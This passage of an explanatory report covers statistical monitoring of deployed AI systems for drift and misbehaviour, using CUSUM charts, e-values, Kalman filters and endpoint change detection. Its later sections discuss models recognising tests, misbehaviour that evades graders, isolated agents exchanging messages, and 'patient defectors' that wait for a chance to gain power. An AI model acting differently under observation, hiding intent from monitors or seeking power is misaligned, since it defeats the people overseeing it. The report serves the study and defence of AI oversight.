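In normal weeks the total stays near zero, but after a 1.5-fold rise it grows by about 0.7 a week. By a standard approximation, this chart takes five weeks on average to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years. An alarm based on each week alone, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 11 weeks to detect the rise. An operator who ran separate charts for 20 behaviours would get a false alarm roughly every four months.

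The reference has to stay fixed. If the operator charts the filter's innovations instead, they shrink as the filter adapts, averaging about 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations in the first three weeks, which is too little for the total to reach the limit. But with a fixed reference, ordinary drift will eventually trigger the chart too, so the operator has to renew the reference from time to time.

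Feng and colleagues simulated an algorithm that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. They charted its two inputs separately from its prediction errors, so that an alarm would help show which had changed. They then introduced a small shift in one input and a larger shift in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The alarm came five patients later.

### When treatment hides the outcome

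Hospitals also face a problem that factories don't. If an algorithm warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall and the staff prevent it, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective algorithm will therefore appear to deteriorate faster.

A possible solution is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this is valid. Suppose an algorithm gives 100 patients a 60 percent risk of nausea after surgery, and doctors treat 80 of them. If the doctors' choice depended only on the predicted risk and chance, about 12 of the 20 untreated patients should become ill, and we can check the algorithm by comparing the actual number with 12.

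If doctors also treat the patients they know are prone to nausea, perhaps only 8 of the 20 become ill. The algorithm then appears to overestimate the risk, but a later change in its accuracy still shows up as long as this bias stays constant. If doctors come to trust the algorithm and treat almost everyone it flags, few high-risk patients go untreated, so changes take longer to detect.

For each possible change date, the paper's chart adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions from that date to the present, then takes the largest total. Its alarm limit adapts as the mix of patients changes. On real surgical records, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a model that nobody had updated, while a model the team kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

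The same ambiguity arises when an operator fixes a tool because of a bad forecast, but if the operator logs the fix, they at least know why the detector fired.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An operator who runs an ordinary test at the 5 percent level every week has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changes. *E-values* avoid this problem by treating evidence as winnings from a bet.

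The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets each week that the rate has risen. The operator then multiplies the stake by how likely that week's measurement is if the rate has risen, divided by how likely it is if the rate hasn't. If nothing has changed, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 to 5 percent, however often the operator checks.

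After a 1.5-fold rise, the stake in the example grows about 2.7-fold in a typical week, so a bet that began on the day of the change reaches $20 in about three weeks. But the stake typically shrinks just as fast while nothing changes, so a bet that began a year earlier is worth almost nothing by then. The operator can instead divide the dollar among 100 possible starting weeks. The bet that starts in the week of the change then has to grow 2,000-fold, from one cent to $20, which takes about eight weeks. The CUSUM chart does the same sums on a log scale but resets the total whenever it would fall below its starting value, so it detects changes faster but will eventually give a false alarm.

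*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies this kind of test to calibration. Its monitor records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution and bets that these positions have stopped following their usual pattern. After an alarm, a histogram of the positions shows whether outcomes are now higher or lower than forecast. The monitor detected slowly expanding drift in 96 percent of runs, but it took an average of 1,919 steps, or about 37 years at one forecast a week.

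### Monitors that share data with the filter

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested combining the two tools by having an e-value test monitor the filter's innovations and widen or reset the filter when it detects a change. The paper used a Kalman filter to correct three forecasting models, including Chronos-2, on five public datasets, such as weather and road traffic. The test raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs on clean data, where its 5 percent guarantee would allow alarms in about seven. On artificial data that met the test's assumptions, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm.

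The guarantee holds only if the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this fails. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are scored against. In a simulation where nothing drifted, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. An operator who checks a seven-day average every day would have the same problem, because consecutive averages share six days. Averages over separate weeks don't overlap, though they may still be correlated for other reasons.

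On the weather data, the filter's response to false alarms also made one model's final error seven to nine times as large, and with the other two models the correction diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the divergence to the step that partly reset the filter's covariance. Temporarily increasing Q without the reset never caused it. The divergence also occurred only when the filter received outcomes immediately, although with realistic delays the errors were still larger than without the monitor.

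A simpler safeguard, limiting the influence of isolated extreme readings, worked better. On one dataset, it reduced the extra error these readings caused from 332 percent to 15 percent, but it did not help when the false readings persisted.

Han and colleagues also found that the correcting filter adapted to a lasting change within one forecast length, after which its errors looked normal again. The original, uncorrected model's errors stayed high. The CUSUM chart uses a fixed reference because a detector needs a forecast that doesn't adapt to the change.

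*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes the same thing inside an AI agent. The agent answered questions by looking up passages, and from the fifth step its search tool returned passages for a different question. The monitor measured how far each passage was from what the agent expected, a gap called the innovation, and averaged the squared distance over three steps. It detected the fault in 79 percent of 120 episodes, about eight steps after the fault began. Without the recovery system, the agent adapted to the wrong passages, so its innovations shrank and it looked stable while it drifted away from the question. The same check flagged only 7 percent of those episodes.

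However, the agent returned to normal in only 3 percent of the detected cases. As Or describes it, the method is a conceptual abstraction. It isn't a working Kalman filter, because it doesn't calculate a gain from estimated variances. It also follows one agent through one task, whereas an operator tracks a rate over weeks.

### Watching an endpoint from outside

A firm that rents a model through an *endpoint*, the address where it sends requests, may never learn when new versions are released. It can compare the model's outputs over time instead.

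Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so a single difference doesn't show a change in the model. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over two sets of replies and measure how far apart the averages are. To judge whether the gap is unusual, they shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets produce a gap at least as large.

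They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using a strict threshold in place of the shuffling test, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no record of the true changes to compare with, and the providers that replied would not share details.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect stability. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But OpenAI, Azure and xAI also had a lower rate of change, about 0.3 a year compared with 1.1 for the other hosts. They made up about a quarter of the tracking time and had only three of the changes, which is too few for a precise comparison.

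Only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other even with randomness turned off. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The search found such prompts for about three quarters of 131 endpoints.

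Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead use the same prompts for every model. They convert the replies into vectors that represent their content, compare them with a baseline, and accumulate the evidence with e-values. When they detect a change, the latest replies become the new baseline. Several of them work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitor.

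| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Behavioural fingerprints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Output text | Output text |
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 a year | $2.20 a year | No published figure |
| Sensitivity in controlled tests | Detects one step of fine-tuning | Nearly as sensitive | Detects a new model version at once, but needs 18 checks for a small change in randomness |

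In the field, B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a change recorded in a provider's public changelog, where requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were redirected to a different 14-billion-parameter one. A provider also confirmed one of Leshin and colleagues' alarms; it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every check of one model triggered an alarm. An endpoint like that has no stable baseline, so a filter can't use its alarms to date a change.

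These methods can date a change to within hours or days, long before an operator has graded enough conversations to see its effect. The filter can then increase Q immediately. But the methods test the endpoint, not the finished product. If a company changes the system prompt in its own app, as happened with Grok on X, requests sent directly to the underlying model may not reveal the change.

### A change can go either way

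These detectors can raise an alarm because a model lies more often or because it runs on a new graphics card. None of them measures misbehaviour itself, so the operator has to decide how an alarm should affect the forecast.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four open model families on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between generations, which by their calculation is 3.6 times as much as sampling noise alone would produce. The score fell in 19 of 40 comparisons. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5 to 51.3 and then fell to 24.7.

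The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the standard ones, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, if a new version is almost as likely to score worse as better, an alarm justifies widening the forecast's error range but not moving its central value.

Even an update that improves average accuracy can make some answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates to small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On one set of 500 programming tasks, each new model still failed between 17 and 40 tasks that the old one had solved. Similarly, an assistant's overall misbehaviour rate could stay level while it rises in coding and falls in ordinary chat, and a filter that tracks only the overall rate would produce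 no innovation.

Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update breaks. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while the size of the shift in probabilities between the two models helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal worked everywhere, so the size of a change in outputs is not a reliable measure of harm. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, where it gained three problems out of 164.

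## When the system reacts to being measured or forecast

The last of the six conditions is that the forecast model accounts for how the system reacts to being measured and forecast. Deployed AI systems and the people who run them do react. If a model behaves differently in tests, an operator can avoid most of the problem by grading real traffic. If developers act on a forecast, the operator can still score it fairly by stating in advance which action it assumes. The most serious threat to the method is misbehaviour that becomes harder to detect as it grows, because the measured rate can stay level while the true rate climbs.

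### Models that recognise tests

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's test runs with its real traffic on three measures of evaluation awareness.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how people or graders oversee it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

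The middle row covers only alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating. On all three measures, simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

The separate copy seems to have relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic came mostly from users testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

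None of these figures measures a change in behaviour. The copy that classified the records read each one afterwards and answered a direct question, whereas the copy that did the task may never have considered whether it was in a test. Even a model that does notice may behave no differently. Williams and colleagues had monitors judge how far reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions, and the monitors found an effect more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But their judgments don't show what the model would have done without that reasoning. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the cues and compare the misbehaviour rates.

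If a model behaves differently only when its reasoning mentions oversight, at most 0.12 percent of real conversations are affected. That is 120 per 100,000, nearly twice the misbehaviour rate of 64 per 100,000 in the worked update, so an operator tracking a rare behaviour can't ignore the effect. In the alignment tests, such reasoning appeared in 62 to 76 percent of samples, so most of a test result could be distorted. The 0.12 percent limit would not apply to a model that reacts to oversight without mentioning it.

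An operator could track how often a model says it is being tested, as one more behaviour in the state. Using a different grader, Williams and colleagues found that this rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4, where simulation had predicted 2.7. A fall like this is ambiguous because a model might recognise tests just as often but mention it less.

### When developers act on a forecast

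Suppose a simulation predicts that a new model will misstate tool results in 200 of every 100,000 replies. The developer patches the problem before release, and the measured rate is 40 per 100,000. The forecast then counts as five times too high. An operator who doesn't account for the patch will conclude that the simulator overestimates problems, and may give too little weight to its next warning.

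*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term *performative prediction* for situations in which making a prediction can change reality. Some predictions are self-fulfilling and others are self-defeating, as when a forecast traffic jam may not form because drivers avoid the road.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts three other scholars' reply that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. This requires the outcome to depend continuously on the prediction.

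In an invented example, a misbehaviour rate would be 100 per 100,000 if nobody intervened, and the developer works harder on the problem when the forecast is higher:

```
outcome = 100 − 0.4 × forecast
```

A forecast of 100 leads to a rate of 60, and a forecast of 60 leads to a rate of 76. A forecast of about 71 leads to a rate of about 71, so that forecast is accurate.

Developers may respond less smoothly. Suppose a team writes a patch only if the forecast exceeds 50, and the patch cuts the rate from 100 to 10. Any forecast above 50 then leads to a rate of 10, and any other forecast leads to a rate of 100, so no forecast comes true.

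*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape the outcomes, but that such predictions are not always desirable. In the patching example, a forecaster could alternate between 50 and 51 so that the outcomes averaged about 50, which would make the forecasts nearly calibrated but useless. In the smoother example, the accurate forecast of 71 leaves users with more misbehaviour than the inaccurate forecast of 100. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence events, since doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

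### Scoring a forecast that people act on

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention in a chain of causes. For an operator, this suggests making a separate forecast for each possible response:

1. Before the release, record a forecast for each action under consideration, such as 200 per 100,000 without a patch and 40 with it.
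2. Log which action the developer takes, and when.
3. Score only the forecast for that action.

Forecasts for the actions developers don't take remain untested, which can hide a bias. If developers patch whenever a forecast is alarming, only the low no-patch forecasts get tested. A simulator that exaggerates high rates could keep doing so unnoticed.

A staged release would test both forecasts. If a random half of users get the patch a week before the rest, the operator can measure both rates in the same week. With 100,000 graded replies from each half, a count of 200 would vary by chance by about 14 and a count of 40 by about 6, so the difference would be clear. If the behaviour is dangerous, delaying the patch to test a forecast would be wrong. The operator could still replay conversations through the unpatched model, but a flaw in the simulator would then affect both the forecast and the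 check.

The filter can treat the patch as a known input:

```
log rate next week = log rate this week + expected effect of the patch + drift
```

If earlier patches cut rates to a quarter on average, with a typical variation of a factor of 2, the operator divides the forecast by four and adds 0.48 to its variance for that week. The new measurement then falls outside the forecast's expected range only if the patch works much better or worse than earlier ones.

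### What influenza forecasters achieved

Influenza forecasters already use ensemble filters on a system that can respond to their forecasts. When people expect a bad season, they may get vaccinated, and officials may close schools or cancel events.

Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck combined an ensemble Kalman filter with a model of how people catch flu, recover and become susceptible again. Nobody can count susceptible people directly, so the filter infers their number from estimates of new cases. It also adjusts the model's parameters, such as how readily the disease spreads. In retrospective tests on New York City from 2003 to 2008, the system generally forecast the peak accurately about seven weeks ahead, according to *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast*.

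In the 2012–13 season, the researchers made weekly forecasts for 108 American cities. UCAR's *Predicting flu season* (2013) reports that they accurately predicted the peak weeks in advance for 60 percent of the cities. Shaman's team then won a forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* records that only 2 of 13 forecasts submitted in mid-December had the right peak week.

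Flu forecasting has since become routine. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CDC combines weekly forecasts from about 30 teams. These forecasts still don't reliably beat a simple baseline. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat it in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The combined forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, but its error ranges became less reliable at longer lead times, and it performed poorly when cases changed quickly.

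The measurements can react too. Shaman's system used Google Flu Trends, which estimated cases from web searches. In January 2013, heavy news coverage probably led more people to search for flu, and case estimates based on Google's data rose to about twice those based on doctors' reports. The filter followed the Google series fairly well even though it was no longer an accurate measure of flu.

This precedent gives only limited reassurance about AI. Shaman's flu model had no term for how people responded to its forecasts, and the early forecasts may have changed few people's behaviour. An AI developer can respond far more strongly to a forecast, since one patch may remove most of a behaviour overnight.

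### Misbehaviour that becomes harder to detect

The correction for an imperfect grader fails if the grader misses a larger share of real cases as misbehaviour increases.

This can happen without the model intending it. If a developer trains away the cases that the grader flags, the remaining cases are the ones the grader tends to miss. Models might also learn to hide their intent. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may do this or reason less legibly, which would weaken graders that rely on the reasoning.

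In this invented example, the true rate starts at 64 per 100,000 and rises by 5 percent a week. The share of cases the grader catches falls just enough to cancel the rise, so it catches 51 cases every week, with no false alarms. The operator still believes the grader catches 80 percent, so the corrected measurement is always 64. The filter uses the measurement error from the worked update and a weekly drift factor of 1.05 for the rate.

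| Weeks of data | True rate | Share caught | Filter's estimate | Stated uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 80% | 64 | factor of 2 |
| 4 | 78 | 66% | 64 | factor of 1.16 |
| 13 | 121 | 42% | 64 | factor of 1.12 |
| 26 | 228 | 22% | 64 | factor of 1.12 |

The number of undetected cases rises from 13 to about 175 per 100,000, while the filter's uncertainty becomes much smaller. By week 26, the filter's estimate is 11 of its own standard deviations from the true value. The innovations don't reveal this error, because every measurement matches its forecast. A cumulative-sum chart of the flags would also stay flat.

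The mistake is in the observation operator, which assumes a constant detection rate. Suppose instead that detection becomes less likely as the true rate rises:

```
share caught  is proportional to  (true rate)^(−a)
flags         are proportional to (true rate)^(1 − a)
```

On the log scale, the observation operator H is then 1 − a, and the gain is PH / (H²P + R). If a is zero, this is the ordinary Kalman filter. In the example a is 1, so the gain is zero and the flags contain no information about the true rate. A filter using the correct H would have made no corrections in 26 weeks, and its uncertainty would have widened slightly, to a factor of 2.1. If a is above 1, flags fall as misbehaviour rises, so a filter that assumes constant detection will show misbehaviour falling.

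The operator can't determine a from flags alone, however long the series. The operator needs a second instrument without the same blind spot, such as a better grader or experts who search for missed cases.

A filter can also underestimate uncertainty if it treats related observations as independent. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their runs were not independent samples. By the effective-number formula used earlier for judges, even an average correlation of 0.05 would make 1,200 runs equivalent to only about 20 independent ones.

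### A model of misbehaviour and monitoring

David Johnston of EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a model in which misbehaviour and the ability to detect it change together. The model covers AI work used to build later AI systems. Some of this work is *uncooperative*, meaning that sufficiently mature audits would later flag it as misbehaviour and that it tends to produce more uncooperative work in successor systems.

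The uncooperative share grows in two ways. Cooperative systems and people produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which Johnston calls *leakage*, and uncooperative AI also propagates itself. Developers remove part of both, but only where they have detected the problem and found a fix:

```
new uncooperative work = (1 − share fixed) × (leakage + self-propagation)
share observed         = monitoring / (monitoring + evasion)
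observed rate          = share observed × true rate
```

People and cooperative AI improve monitoring. Evasion increases as uncooperative AI works on it and as expanding automation gives monitors more to cover. Johnston measures progress by the growth of AI labour instead of by dates, so the model doesn't require a forecast of how fast AI will advance.

His central estimate starts with observed misbehaviour of 2.5 percent. He assumes monitoring detects half of the total, so he puts the true rate at 5 percent. In his model, the uncooperative share then rises and settles at about 25 percent. It would stay below 10 percent, his threshold for high risk, if leakage were half as large, if developers put three times as much effort into monitoring, or if they fixed known problems about six times as fast.

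When the equations settle at a true rate of 25 percent, monitoring detects about a third of misbehaviour, so the observed rate is about 8.5 percent. The true rate has risen fivefold and the observed rate 3.4-fold, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.25. Johnston gives two reasons why the signal weakens but doesn't vanish: uncooperative AI adds only a little to the evasion that growing automation already causes, and it has to operate for some time before it can develop new ways to hide. A sudden jump in misbehaviour should therefore show up as a hump in the observed rate before concealment catches up.

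Johnston also ran the model many times with different parameters, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. Of the runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour came to equal human labour, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of those where it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's rate indefinitely, so Johnston concludes that a clean record can't prove a system is safe.

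Johnston readily admits that his predictions are weak. Leakage and self-propagation matter most, but he has only rough proxies and general arguments for how they will develop. He assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but sees no strong reason why the figure shouldn't be 10. He also treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5 percent instead of 25. All these figures assume that policy and safety effort stay fixed, so a strong response to a warning would invalidate them, just as a patch invalidates a forecast.

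### Keeping uncertainty from growing

Johnston mainly hopes models like this will help keep AI development in a good state, not predict where it will end. The proposal assumes people have other grounds for believing that AI systems are mostly cooperative now. While the systems remain mostly cooperative, monitoring should keep the uncertainty about the uncooperative share bounded, and delays should be short enough for developers to see a clear warning and respond before that share becomes dangerous. The monitoring wouldn't need to be accurate after uncooperative AI had become dominant.

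To measure the true rate, Johnston suggests re-auditing each old model with every new generation of audit tools, on tasks typical of the model's time. If the tools keep improving but stop finding more misbehaviour in the old model, they have probably found most of it. Comparing that total with the original audit shows how much the original missed. These repeat audits would provide the second instrument required by the filter, but the scores in Anthropic's model cards have not yet levelled off in this way.

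The answer also arrives late. Suppose an audit establishes a past rate of 3 percent to within a factor of 1.3, and the rate drifts by a factor of 1.25 a week, as in the worked update. If the audit describes the system as it was 26 weeks ago, today's rate is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 and has about a 15 percent chance of already exceeding 10 percent. If the delay is eight weeks, the uncertainty is a factor of 2 and the chance is about 4 percent. Johnston suggests that developers could build new AI using older systems whose behaviour they know better, which would allow time to complete the audits.

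The hardest objection concerns *patient defectors*, AI systems that do almost nothing wrong while they wait for a rare chance to gain power with little risk of detection. Their ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do given that chance. If their number grew unnoticed, operators could no longer use the monitoring system to guarantee that the share of uncooperative systems was stable.

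Johnston replies that a small minority of defectors would struggle to stop others from improving the monitoring. If they could sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research, they would find it hard to prevent a particular discovery. If they spread by a deliberate strategy, the much larger cooperative side would probably find that strategy first in its own tests. If they became more common without one, new audits would often keep finding misbehaviour in old models for longer than before, and that delay would be a warning. He considers these answers plausible but does not claim to have proved them.

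The replies are strongest if cooperative systems dominate at the start, which monitoring alone can't establish. They also work better against defectors that leave traces as they spread than against one that waits for a single opportunity. A filter is updated using repeated small errors in its forecasts, and a system that waits might produce none until it acts.
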